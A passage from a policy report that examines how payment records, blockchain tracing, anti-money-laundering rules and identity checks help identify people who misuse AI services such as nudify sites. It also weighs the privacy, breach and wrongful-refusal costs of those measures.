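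Storm-1152, a Vietnam-based group, created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts to sell to other criminals. After Microsoft seized the group's infrastructure, fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60 percent. This is one of the few measured results on the list, and it did not depend on naming anyone. Microsoft does not report how long the drop lasted.

### San Francisco's suit against nudify sites

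A victim of a fake nude image can rarely tell which site made it. The images carry no marks that link them to a site, as San Francisco's chief deputy city attorney, Yvonne Meré, explained in the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit* (2024). The city therefore sued the operators of 16 of the most popular sites in August 2024. Those sites had received 200 million visits in six months.

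At first, the city did not know who owned some of the sites. By March 2025 it had identified more owners, and the San Francisco City Attorney's *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2025) lists five companies and five people. Two of the people ran their sites together, so there are nine operators. *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports where the case stood in February 2026, and the table shows the six operators whose status it gives.

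| Operator | Location | Payment methods, according to the complaint | Position in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briver | New Mexico | Cards, PayPal, cryptocurrency | Settled |
| An individual | Illinois | Cryptocurrency | Settled |
| Itai Tech | United Kingdom | PayPal, cryptocurrency | Default judgment expected |
| Defirex | Estonia | Cards, PayPal, cryptocurrency | Default judgment expected |
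| CodeBionic Labs | Estonia | Cards, PayPal, Apple Pay, Google Pay, cryptocurrency | Default judgment expected |
| An individual | China | Cryptocurrency | City still trying to deliver the lawsuit |

Both defendants who settled are in the United States. The city expected to win default judgments against three foreign companies, meaning the court would rule against them because they didn't respond to the lawsuit, but the city may never collect any money from them. A defendant's location seems to have mattered more than whether the city knew the defendant's name, though six operators are too few to establish a pattern.

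*SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites using AI* (Pena, 2025) provides the best evidence that payments helped lead the city to the sites' owners. City Attorney David Chiu told Pena that his office tracked the first ten sites partly by contacting companies whose search engines or payment methods the sites were using. His account does not separate the payment companies' contribution from that of the search engine companies, or show which owners either helped identify.

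Taking only cryptocurrency did not keep an operator anonymous. The city named the individuals in Illinois and China, who accepted nothing else as far as it knew. The other seven operators also took ordinary payments, which would have given investigators more companies to ask. The two Estonian companies share a registered address and a contact address in Tallinn, which might link them, although unrelated companies often use the same registration agent.

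The penalties so far look affordable. Briver agreed to pay $100,000 and never to run such a site again, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). Lakatos's estimate of up to $36 million a year for 85 sites averages up to about $424,000 per site. At that rate, $100,000 would be about six weeks' income for two sites, the number the city says Briver ran. Briver's actual income is not public, and the permanent ban may have cost it more than the fine.

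By February 2026, 11 sites had closed, at least to visitors in California. Some of the companies that register web addresses had helped the city take sites down, so not every closure required the operator's name or a payment record. In its complaint, the city warned that the operators were likely to reopen their sites or start similar ones unless the court stopped them.

### Three trails to Clothoff

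Clothoff, the site that kept opening new PayPal accounts after PayPal banned it, shows that tracing payments can turn up a name without establishing who is in charge.

Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) began with accounts that were collecting money for Clothoff, under false descriptions, on an online video game marketplace. One account's profile named a company registered in Delaware, whose chief executive was an entrepreneur living in Spain. A second named a New Zealand company, and official records showed that the same man owned 96 of its 100 shares. He did not respond to Bellingcat's questions. Bellingcat describes him as a figurehead who "may be" behind the network, and no court has ruled on the claim.

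The Guardian also followed payments to Clothoff that year, and they led to a different company, Texture Oasis, registered in London. San Francisco's complaint attributes Clothoff to Sol Ecom, a Florida company with an address in a Los Angeles apartment. All three companies could be parts of one operation, or they could be intermediaries that handle money for people not named in any of the records.

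Belanger (2025) reports in *Nudify app's plan to dominate deepfake porn hinges on Reddit, docs show* that the German magazine Der Spiegel later identified four people behind Clothoff through a database left open online, rather than through payments.

The marketplace said it allowed only verified businesses to sell and audited them periodically. Both accounts belonged to registered companies, so a check of their papers would probably have found nothing wrong. To detect the problem, the marketplace needed to know what buyers were really receiving. It suspended the sellers after Bellingcat contacted it.

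### Meta's suit in Hong Kong

In June 2025, Meta avoided the problem of a foreign defendant by suing Joy Timeline HK, the company behind a group of nudify apps called CrushAI, in its home courts in Hong Kong. Meta's *Taking Action Against 'Nudify' Apps* (2025) says the company had repeatedly evaded Meta's ad reviews. The suit aimed to stop CrushAI from advertising on Meta's platforms, so even a complete victory would not shut down the apps.

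Meta sells the advertising, so it presumably had payment details for the accounts that bought it. Meta does not say whether those details led to Joy Timeline. Indicator found that CrushAI had used hundreds of advertiser accounts and dozens of web domains over the previous year, so Meta would have had many accounts' details to compare. On the day Meta announced the suit, Indicator quickly found 13 CrushAI advertisements still running.

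Meta had also begun sharing information about nudify services with other technology companies, including more than 3,800 web addresses by June. Sharing payment details might help those companies more, because web addresses are easy to replace, but it would also raise more serious privacy questions.

### Front companies for AI chips

Bank records play a clearer part in prosecutions for smuggling AI chips to China. The chips are expensive, and buyers often pay by bank transfer, which records a payer's name and a country.

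In August 2025 the US Justice Department announced charges against two people who ran ALX Solutions, a California company. Its export papers listed shipments of chips to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Prosecutors said those companies did not appear to have paid for the chips. The money came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024. The mismatch between recipient and payer was evidence that the stated destination was false.

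Someone had to compare the payment and shipping records, because neither would have been enough on its own. A bank can see that a Chinese company paid an American computer business, and a customs officer can see a shipment to Singapore, but such payments and shipments are usually lawful.

Three months later, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through a Tampa company called Janford Realtor. They said the company had never handled any real estate, despite its name. They alleged that the group received more than $3.89 million in transfers from China and exported about 400 Nvidia A100 chips. A bank that compared Janford's transfers with its stated business would have had good reason to ask questions.

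The largest of these cases is also the best established, because in October 2025 Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling chips. The Justice Department said they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips, and it traced more than $50 million of the funding to China.

The department's announcements do not make clear whether the bank transfers prompted any of these investigations or only helped to prove the cases later. The cases are also a poor guide to ordinary AI misuse. A $1 million transfer into a small company's account is much easier to notice than a $5 card payment to OpenAI. The defendants also ran businesses in the United States, where police could arrest them, while the buyers who sent the money were mostly in China.

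### How investigators follow bitcoin

Because Bitcoin's public ledger lists addresses but no names, an investigator has to work out which addresses belong to the same person and then who that person is.

Suppose an investigator buys credits from a nudify site and pays 0.3 bitcoin to address A. The ledger later shows the following transactions (small fees are omitted here).

| Transaction | Coins come from | Coins go to |
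|---|---|---|
| 1 | The investigator | A receives 0.3 |
| 2 | An unknown customer | B receives 0.5 |
| 3 | A (0.3) and B (0.5) | An address with a long history receives 0.6; C receives 0.2 |
| 4 | C (0.2) | A cryptocurrency exchange receives 0.2 |

In transaction 3, someone spent the coins at A and B together. Each address has its own secret key, and spending from both requires both keys, so the same person probably controls them. This is the *common-input* inference. The investigator has now linked B to the site without paying B.

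A bitcoin payment has to spend the whole of each sum it draws on, much as a shopper hands over a whole banknote. The software usually sends the change to a new address that the payer controls. Transaction 3 sent coins to two addresses, one with a long history and C, which had never appeared before. C therefore probably received the change, which would mean that A, B and C belong to the same owner.

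The steps so far only establish links. The investigator can get a name from transaction 4 if the exchange has carried out a KYC check. The investigator recognises the exchange's address and obtains a court order, and the exchange hands over the identity document of the customer whose account received the coins.

Each step adds doubt. If, for illustration, the common-input inference is 95 percent likely to be right, the change inference 90 percent, and the inference that the exchange's customer runs the site 80 percent, the whole chain is right only about 68 percent of the time. The doubt in the last step comes from outside the ledger, because people can lend their names to an exchange account just as they can to a bank account.

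Meiklejohn, McCoy and colleagues made 344 transactions with exchanges, shops, gambling sites and other services to learn some of their addresses for *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013). They then used the two inferences to link more than 1.8 million addresses to named services. They did not identify individual users, but they showed that large exchanges were hard to avoid.

### What tracing has achieved

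None of the AI cases described above publicly relies on blockchain tracing, so the best evidence comes from other crimes.

Welcome to Video was a site that sold videos of child sexual abuse for bitcoin. When the US Justice Department announced the case in October 2019, it reported that the site had received at least 420 bitcoin, then worth more than $370,000, in at least 7,300 transactions. Investigators traced payments through exchanges to the site's users. Police around the world arrested at least 337 people and rescued at least 23 children whom users were abusing.

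The average payment was only about $50, so tracing can work for sums close to what a nudify customer might spend. Unlike most of the AI cases, this case exposed buyers as well as the seller. But the investigation was easier because the site failed to hide its server's internet address and the seized server held records of its users. The operator served 18 months in prison in South Korea, where he lived, and a court there refused to extradite him to the United States.

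In the Colonial Pipeline case, the FBI recovered ransom money without naming anyone. In May 2021 the company, which supplies fuel to much of the eastern United States, paid hackers about 75 bitcoin, then worth roughly $4.4 million, to unlock its computers. The FBI followed the coins through several addresses and seized 63.7 of them a month later. That was about 85 percent of the bitcoin, but it was worth only $2.3 million because the price had fallen.

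To recover the coins, the FBI had to trace them and also obtain the private key to the last address. It has not explained how it got the key. The seizure took away most of the hackers' gain, and by Becker's reasoning, such seizures should deter others if they happen often enough.

### How reliable tracing is

Meiklejohn and colleagues had no list of the addresses' true owners, so they estimated the errors in their change inference by looking for supposed change addresses that later behaved unlike change addresses. With the simplest version of the rule, about 13 percent looked wrong. The figure fell to 0.17 percent after they allowed for the unusual behaviour of a gambling site and waited a week before labelling an address.

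Even a small error rate can be serious because one false link joins two whole groups of addresses. An early version of the method merged Mt. Gox, then the largest exchange, with the drug market Silk Road and several other services into a single group of 1.6 million addresses. An investigator who trusted that result could have mistaken the exchange's ordinary customers for drug dealers.

The common-input inference also misses many of the addresses in a wallet. *Data-Driven De-Anonymization in Bitcoin* (Nick, 2015) used a software flaw to learn which addresses belonged to 37,585 bitcoin wallets. Given one address, the inference found on average about 69 percent of the addresses in the same wallet. A missed address usually matters less to a court than a false link, because it hides part of a suspect's activity but doesn't implicate an innocent person.

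Blockchain tracing was disputed in the trial of Roman Sterlingov. Prosecutors accused him of running Bitcoin Fog, but he said he had only been a customer. Bitcoin Fog was a *mixing service*, which pools many people's coins and pays out different ones so that the ledger no longer connects sender and receiver. The Justice Department said the service had handled more than 1.2 million bitcoin over ten years, worth about $400 million at the time of the transactions.

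Part of the evidence came from software made by the tracing company Chainalysis. The defence argued that nobody outside the company could check how it grouped addresses. A Chainalysis witness acknowledged that she knew of no scientific study measuring the software's error rate. The judge allowed the evidence in February 2024, and the defence was free to challenge it in front of the jury. The jury convicted Sterlingov in March, and he was sentenced to twelve and a half years.

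The verdict does not establish that the software is accurate, because the jury could have given more weight to other evidence. Prosecutors also traced the payment for Bitcoin Fog's web address, through a series of currency exchanges in 2011, to an account in Sterlingov's name. In *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, Möser and Narayanan (2022) noted that researchers still had not rigorously evaluated the usual methods for grouping addresses. To help with such evaluation, they assembled a set of transactions whose change outputs were known. Ideally, a court that relies on a commercial tool would see how it performs on data of that kind.

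Mixing services weaken both inferences, and *privacy coins* go further by hiding addresses or amounts on the ledger. In either case, an investigator may have to rely on records from before or after the concealment, such as an old payment made under a real name.

The two inferences are also much less useful for tracing stablecoins, which three of the 17 shadow APIs accept. Most stablecoins run on ledgers where each payment comes from one address and leaves no change, so investigators can't infer anything from coins spent together. They can still follow the payments to an exchange. The stablecoin's issuer can also often freeze the tokens at an address without knowing who owns them.

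## Evaluations of anti-money-laundering rules as a whole

An exchange can often name the customer behind a bitcoin address because anti-money-laundering (AML) rules make it check identities. Egan and Heim, among others, want to adapt these rules for AI, so the rules' record in banking matters. The main evaluations show that authorities recover very little criminal money, although investigators make heavy use of the reports that banks file. The evaluations do not show whether crime has fallen.

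### How much criminal money authorities recover

One way to judge AML rules is to divide the money that authorities take from criminals by the money that criminals make. *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (Pietschmann and Walker, 2011) gives this ratio in a study for the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime. *Anti-money laundering* (Pol, 2020) gives a later worldwide estimate, and *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (Europol, 2016) covers the European Union.

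| Estimate | Money taken from criminals each year | Criminal money each year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pietschmann and Walker, world, 2009 | About $3.2 billion (calculated from the share) | $1.6 trillion available for laundering | About 0.2% |
| Pol, world | $3 billion | $3 trillion | 0.1% |
| Europol, EU, frozen or seized | €2.4 billion | €110 billion | 2.2% |
| Europol, EU, finally confiscated | €1.2 billion | €110 billion | 1.1% |

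Nobody can count criminal income directly. Pietschmann and Walker combined earlier estimates made by different methods and concluded that criminals earned about $2.1 trillion in 2009, or 3.6 percent of the world's economic output. They put the plausible range at 2.3 to 5.5 percent. They warn that no method is a "gold standard" and that every study has biases or gaps. Europol repeats an older criticism that many such totals are "mythical numbers".

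The choice of total largely determines the result. Europol's €110 billion came from a separate research project and equals about 0.9 percent of the EU's output. If Europol had used the UN figure of 3.6 percent, the share frozen would have been about 0.5 percent rather than 2.2 percent for the same police work.

The amount recovered is uncertain too. Europol asked national asset recovery offices for figures from 2010 to 2014. Twenty-one offices gave totals for frozen assets, but only 15 gave totals for confiscated ones. Europol dropped each year's highest and lowest figures for frozen assets, averaged the rest, and scaled the result up to the whole EU. The highest figures it dropped ranged from €4.4 billion to €9.1 billion, and each was larger than its estimate for the entire EU that year. These high figures may reflect an unusual way of valuing property. If they were right, the EU froze well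 over twice as much as Europol estimated.

Newer figures have similar problems. A working paper from Cyprus's presidency of the EU Council puts organised crime's income at €139 billion or more a year and the share confiscated at under 2 percent, according to Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%*. UK authorities recovered £243.3 million in the year to March 2024, according to the Home Office's *Economic Crime Plan 2* (2025), which also calls it "a realistic possibility" that £100 billion a year is laundered through the UK or its companies. The amount recovered is 0.24 percent of £100 billion, but that figure includes money that may never come within reach of the British police.

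Even an exact percentage would not measure what the rules achieve. It would overstate their effect by including cash that police seize in raids without any help from a bank, and it would miss cases where a bank turns away a money launderer, because nothing is recovered. The rules are also meant to prevent serious crime, and Pol complains that governments never set a way to measure whether they do.

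### What happens to suspicious activity reports

US banks and other firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports, which they must file whenever a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day, suspicious or not. Authorised users searched FinCEN's database more than 63.9 million times.

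The most informative figures on how investigators use the reports come from the criminal investigation branch of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Almost 89 percent of its investigations in 2025 involved a main suspect who was the subject of at least one report, according to the IRS (2026), but only 11.7 percent began with a report. FinCEN adds that suspicious activity reports started 89.3 percent of the investigations that began with a report, which is about one in ten of all the branch's investigations.

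Critics say this is a poor result for so many reports. In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Anthony (2026) uses figures from earlier years to estimate that the IRS opened about 2,631 criminal investigations in 2025. Based on FinCEN's percentages, about 308 of them would have begun with a report of any kind, and 275 with a suspicious activity report. But three-quarters of the 28.7 million reports were routine cash reports, and the IRS is only one of hundreds of agencies with access to them.

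FinCEN gives no comparable figure for the FBI. It counts 5,957 people "tied to" reports whom the FBI arrested in 2025, and 2,795 who were convicted. Reports were linked to 38.8 percent of the FBI's active investigations into complex financial crime and 15.1 percent of those into international terrorism. None of these figures shows whether the FBI would have caught the same people anyway.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that law enforcement agencies accessed less than 3 percent of the 167 million cash reports filed over ten years. That figure covers access during 2023, the last full year GAO examined. Investigators mostly search the database for a suspect's name, so reports that name many people are more likely to come up. Agencies accessed 52 percent of the reports naming more than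 50 parties. Most agencies told GAO that they could have used suspicious activity reports instead, which suggests that the government could collect far fewer cash reports without losing much.

Little is known about the results of this searching. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) reports that agencies usually don't track whether reports were useful, so FinCEN can't tell banks which ones helped. In FinCEN's latest survey, 91 percent of respondents called the data valuable for detecting and deterring crime, but FinCEN warns that the low response rate may make the results less useful. The response rate for its surveys from 2018 to 2022 was between 2 and 10 percent, according to GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024). GAO asked the Justice Department to find a way to track the outcomes of investigations across the government. The office working on this closed in July 2025, and GAO still lists the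 request as unmet.

The UK received 866,616 suspicious activity reports in the year to March 2025, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes*. When the Home Office tried to connect such reports with results, it found that they helped the authorities deny criminals £230.4 million in the year to March 2023, or 36 percent of all the assets denied that year. But the figure in separate records is £272.6 million for just one type of report, in which a firm asks permission to go ahead with a suspicious transaction. One type can't contribute more than the total, so the two sets of records must cover different things.

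### Costs, and the case for the rules

Pol, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), estimates that compliance costs businesses more than $300 billion a year worldwide, over a hundred times what authorities recover. For the United States, Anthony cites $59 billion, a figure from a company that sells compliance services. GAO studied 11 banks and found that verifying customers' identities accounted for 29 percent of their compliance costs and reporting for 28 percent, according to Reg Report's *Smaller banks pay more for BSA compliance, report finds* (2020). In *Anti-Money Laundering*, Judge and Kashyap (2024) write that the system is "complicated, expensive and seems far from effective", but acknowledge that its effectiveness is hard to measure.

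Comparing costs with recoveries leaves out the benefit of any crime the rules prevent. Pietschmann and Walker cite research that drug abuse costs society about twice what organised crime earns from drugs. If the same ratio held for all crime, preventing $150 billion of criminal income would save society $300 billion, enough to cover Pol's estimate of what the rules cost. That $150 billion is only 5 percent of the $3 trillion he thinks criminals make. The rules could therefore be worth their cost even if authorities seized almost nothing, but none of these evaluations shows that they prevent that much crime.

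The evidence that the rules change how criminals behave is better. Officials from most of the agencies GAO interviewed said criminals know about the $10,000 cash rule and try to avoid it. Many added that this makes criminals easier to catch in other ways, for example when they split up their deposits. Financial institutions reported more than 900,000 cases of suspected splitting a year from 2019 to 2023. Those customers had apparently changed their plans because of the rule, though they may have kept committing the crimes that produced the cash.

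Defenders can also point out that a report may help an investigation it didn't start, by showing where a suspect banks or who deposited cash on a company's behalf. Anthony replies that if reports mostly help once police have a suspect, police could get a warrant for the bank's records instead. A warrant is less useful when police don't know which bank to ask, but US investigators can already use FinCEN to ask thousands of financial institutions whether they hold accounts for someone reasonably suspected of money laundering or terrorism. In 2025 they asked about 6,883 people and companies and received 64,259 positive answers, about nine for each.

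This method still depends on banks knowing who their customers are, so it is a stronger argument for identity checks and good records than for mass reporting. An AI company could likewise keep reliable records and search them when investigators have a suspect, without reporting every unusual payment to the government.

Authorities recover much more when they know early which payment to follow. FinCEN's Rapid Response Program helps victims of online fraud whose money has gone abroad. In 2025 victims and their banks reported losses of $362.6 million to the program, and foreign partners froze $182.2 million, about half. That share is hundreds of times the 0.2 percent that Pietschmann and Walker estimated for criminal money in general, though these cases are unusual because someone had noticed the crime and asked for help.

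### Registers of company owners

A register of beneficial owners lets investigators find out who owns or controls a company without first finding its bank. The United States started one in January 2024 but narrowed it before anyone could test it properly. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted all American companies, which cut the number that had to report their owners from about 32.5 million to 124,000, according to GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026). The government made the exemption permanent in August 2026.

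Six federal agencies had access to the register in a pilot programme. Their searches fell sharply in October 2024 and generally stayed low until at least March 2026. FinCEN attributes the decline to lawsuits, changes to the programme and the exemption. But the decline began two months before a court first paused the reporting deadlines and five months before the exemption. Most companies had until January 2025 to file, so investigators may have searched less because they found too little in the register.

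The UK has estimated the value of its company register for fighting crime by asking businesses with AML duties how much they would pay for the information. The answers averaged about £4,400 a year per business, or £170 million to £460 million in total. Recent reforms, including identity checks on company directors, might nearly double that value. But a business that must check its customers' owners would pay for a quick way to do so even if the checks never exposed a criminal. The estimate therefore measures how much the register helps businesses comply, which may be quite different from how much crime it prevents.

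The register also contained many false details. Between March 2024 and March 2025, the UK removed more than 106,000 addresses that companies had used without permission. The government plans to publish an evaluation of the reforms by 2028, which may give a better idea of their effect on crime. The randomised emails to sellers of shell companies, described earlier, isolated an effect on whether the sellers asked for documents rather than on crime.

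### How AI services differ from banks

Some features of AI services make misuse easier to detect than money laundering, and others make it harder.

| Feature | Banks | AI companies | Finding misuse actors is |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the firm sees | Payments, but often not their purpose | Payments, prompts and answers | Easier |
| Number of firms | About 335,000 businesses file reports to FinCEN | A few companies run the most capable closed models | Easier for those models |
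| Size of payments | Large profits have to go somewhere | A few dollars may be enough | Harder |
| Timing | Money often keeps moving after the crime | Harm can come before any suspicious pattern | Harder |
| Where reports go | A national body collects them | No central body collects reports of AI misuse in general | Harder |

The main advantage AI companies have over banks is that they can read a customer's prompts before deciding whether an odd payment matters. A bank usually has to guess whether a crime lies behind an odd transfer, and may report it to be safe. An AI company could therefore send investigators far fewer reports, each with much stronger evidence. This advantage disappears when the customer runs an open-weight model on a rented server.

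Small payments are a serious problem for any system modelled on banking. According to GAO, US banks must generally report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, and a customer could buy $5 of API credit almost a thousand times before reaching that total. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because such payments look ordinary. Bank monitoring is better suited to sellers of abusive services, because a seller such as a nudify site has to collect money from thousands of people and move it to its owner.

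Payment records are less useful for preventing harm that happens quickly. Someone may make a fake nude image of a classmate within minutes of their first payment, before the company has any pattern to notice. The records may still help to identify that person afterwards and stop them if they return. They are more likely to prevent harm in long campaigns, such as distillation or scams, where the harm builds up over many requests.

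The lack of a central body makes it harder to connect evidence from different companies. More than 7,200 American financial institutions have registered to share information with each other about suspected money laundering or terrorism, and over 65,480 of the suspicious activity reports filed in 2025 mentioned such sharing. AI companies' arrangements for sharing information are smaller and less formal. In the UK, firms describing themselves as IT or software companies filed only 46 of the 866,616 suspicious activity reports, though not all AI misuse would belong in a system built for money laundering.

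A central body would also have to give the right investigators access to its data. In 2020, more than 85 percent of federal law enforcement agencies could search FinCEN's database directly, but only 1 percent of local ones could, according to American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says*. Local access matters for AI misuse because a teenager targeted with a fake nude image is more likely to go to the local police than to the FBI.

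More than fifty years after the Bank Secrecy Act became law, the US government still has no complete record of what the reports filed under it achieve. If governments create a reporting system for AI misuse, they could avoid this mistake by tracking results from the start. Investigators could record whether each report opened a case, helped with an existing one or went unused. AI companies, unlike banks, could also measure whether the reported kind of misuse became less common on their services.

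## Costs to privacy, security and lawful users

Identity checks and payment controls also burden lawful customers. Thieves can steal the documents customers submit, and companies can refuse customers by mistake. How serious these risks are depends largely on what a company keeps after a check and whether a customer can challenge a refusal.

### Stolen identity documents

In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that thieves had broken into 5CA, one of its customer service contractors. Discord estimated in *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) that about 70,000 users may have had photographs of their identity documents exposed. The thieves claimed to have over 2 million such photographs, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*.

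The stolen data may also have included names, email and internet addresses, messages to support staff, purchase histories and the last four digits of payment cards. Investigators and blackmailers would both want records like these to connect an account with a person.

5CA used the documents to review users' appeals about their age. If it had deleted every document right after the first check, thieves would have found less, but staff would have had more trouble correcting mistakes. Anthropic faces the same choice with the documents Persona holds for it.

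A much larger breach came to light in September 2026. A criminal service called Nexus was selling scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian driving licences. *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* (Krebs, 2026) traces them to IDScan.net, a Louisiana company that checks documents for other businesses. The company says intruders had access to part of its systems from April to early September.

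IDScan's preliminary estimate is 13 to 15 million people, about a tenth of the number of licences the thieves advertised. But *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the company had not seen all the stolen data, because the thieves wanted payment for it. The true number could therefore be much higher.

IDScan kept every scan by default, and customers on its cheapest plan could not change that setting. Other companies' retention practices are often unknown. Krebs cites a September 2026 review of 26 vendors of document-checking products, and ten of those vendors published nothing about how long they keep images.

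In November, members of Congress wrote to IDScan, Persona and three other companies to ask how they store and share data. The letter does not mean that Persona had suffered a breach. Persona's storage periods can be short, as in a small Discord test of Persona's checks, where submitted information could be stored for up to seven days, according to Fortune (2026).

Breaches can also weaken identity checks elsewhere. Some of the IDScan records include infrared and ultraviolet images of a licence's hidden security features, and experts warned that forgers could use them as templates. If convincing fakes became cheaper as a result, people misusing AI services could spend less to replace closed accounts. A live selfie check should still stop someone who has only a stolen scan.

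### A name attached to conversations

Attaching verified names to AI conversations would make the theft of those records more harmful. The conversations may show that a user has an embarrassing illness, is planning a divorce or is about to report an employer to the authorities, while a passport scan identifies someone but reveals little about their life. A thief who had the names could search millions of conversations for a colleague or a politician, instead of having to work out who wrote each one from clues in the text.

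Persona holds the identity images for Anthropic, so a thief who broke into only one of the two companies would not get both the images and the conversations. But a government with a valid legal demand could approach both companies, and an account's billing name may identify its owner anyway. According to *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack* (Smalley, 2026), the members of Congress warned in their letter that foreign adversaries could infer Americans' behaviour from commercial data linked to government documents.

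People who know that their name is attached to what they ask may avoid lawful but sensitive questions. No study appears to have measured this for AI services, but in *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by about a fifth after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of US surveillance in June 2013. Most readers of those articles were presumably just curious.

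Laws that require pornography sites to check visitors' ages are a closer parallel. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang et al., 2025) found that in US states that had passed such laws, searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51 percent, while searches for the largest site that did not comply rose by 48 percent. The complying site had blocked visitors in most of these states, so the fall does not show how many people would refuse an ID check. But many users evidently looked for a site with no check. If lawful AI users did the same, they might end up using unregulated resellers that keep a full record of their conversations.

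### Lawful users who are turned away

The World Bank estimates that more than 800 million people have no official proof of identity. A larger group has identification that a particular company won't accept. OpenAI's check on organisations, for example, requires a physical document from a country where OpenAI offers its API, so a refugee with papers from elsewhere might fail it.

People with acceptable documents can also fail identity checks, and some groups may fail more often than others. In 2024, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues published a test of five commercial identity-checking systems on 3,991 people. Two systems treated all the groups in the study alike, though one of them wrongly rejected about 10.5 percent of honest users. Another system rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others. A system can therefore have a low average error rate but a high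 one for a minority of customers.

Because no refusal figures have been published, the public evidence on wrongly refused AI users consists of individual complaints. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a user who had been a member of the company's security programme since April describes losing access through their work email address, which was not eligible for the newly required account protection. OpenAI's support staff suggested opening a personal account. The user did so and completed Persona's check, but was then told that their identity could not be verified or the account was ineligible. OpenAI's limit of one verified account per person might explain the refusal, but the message did not give a reason.

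A second user recorded the data exchanged between their browser and OpenAI. The data listed the account as eligible before the check, and OpenAI marked the verification as failed afterwards. The user asked only whether OpenAI's record matched Persona's result. Support staff repeatedly replied that they could not override results, explain them or offer a retry or an appeal. These two cases show how hard it can be for a customer to find out whether a refusal was wrong, though they do not prove that either one was. OpenAI has acknowledged at least one technical fault in the same verification process.

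Banks sometimes turn away whole groups of customers because examining each one costs more than the business is worth, a practice called *de-risking*. In 2018 GAO estimated that 80 percent of banks near the southwestern US border had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. About the same share limited or refused accounts for customers who would have drawn closer attention from regulators. Some of those customers may have been criminals, but others ran ordinary businesses that handled a lot of cash.

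AI companies could face similar pressure if governments fined them for failing to detect a customer who misuses their services but not for refusing an honest one. A company might then stop serving independent security researchers or customers from certain countries. Some of those customers would probably turn to unauthorised sellers, as many academics without official access already have.

### Payment companies and lawful games

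Payment companies can also restrict what lawful businesses sell. In July 2025 Valve, which runs the game store Steam, removed many games with sexual themes, reportedly hundreds. It also banned content that might break the rules of payment processors, card networks or banks. About a week later a smaller store, itch.io, hid all its adult material from search.

Both stores acted after an Australian campaign group, Collective Shout, urged payment companies to stop handling payments for games that depict rape, incest and child sexual abuse. The measures at itch.io went much further and also affected adult games with none of those themes. The store made its free adult games visible again within about a week. Because those games involved no payments, their return suggests that payment companies' concerns had determined what customers could find.

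None of the payment companies accepted responsibility for choosing the games. On 1 August Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that Mastercard had declined to deal with it directly, and that its payment processors had passed on the objection, citing a Mastercard rule against transactions that might harm its brand. Visa said it made no moral judgements about legal purchases but required extra safeguards for merchants with a higher risk of illegal activity. Stripe told itch.io that its banking partners prevented it from supporting sexually explicit content.

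These replies can all be true. A network can write a broad rule, a bank can interpret it cautiously, and a processor can pass the demand to the store. If the store then removes a game, its developer has no obvious place to appeal.

Banks also have a financial reason to be cautious. Suppose a bank earns $2,000 a year from a store's adult games and expects a $25,000 fine if one proves illegal. Once the chance of a fine exceeds 8 percent, the bank is better off refusing all of them, even though they are probably lawful. The same calculation applies to AI image services, where a bank cannot easily tell fake nudes of real people from lawful adult art. A narrow rule against images of identifiable people without their consent would give banks less reason for such caution than a rule about a network's reputation.

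In August 2025, President Trump ordered US bank regulators to act against banks that refuse customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business. A bank may still refuse a merchant because of legal or financial risk, so the order might not have helped the game developers.

### What investigators can see

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches. The police generally need a warrant, which a judge issues only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. But in *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the cheques and deposit slips his bank held, because he had given the information to the bank voluntarily and its employees saw it in the ordinary course of business. Under this rule, called the *third-party doctrine*, investigators can often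 obtain payment records with a subpoena, a demand that does not require probable cause.

The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which concerned seven days of location records from a phone company. It treated these records differently from bank records because they revealed far more about a person's life, and because people did not truly choose to share them, given that a phone is indispensable in modern society.

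The U.S. Supreme Court extended this protection in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. Police investigating a bank robbery had used a warrant to find out whose phones had been nearby. The government argued that two hours of Google location data was too little to count as a search, and that the suspect had chosen to turn on the service that recorded it. The Court rejected both arguments and sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

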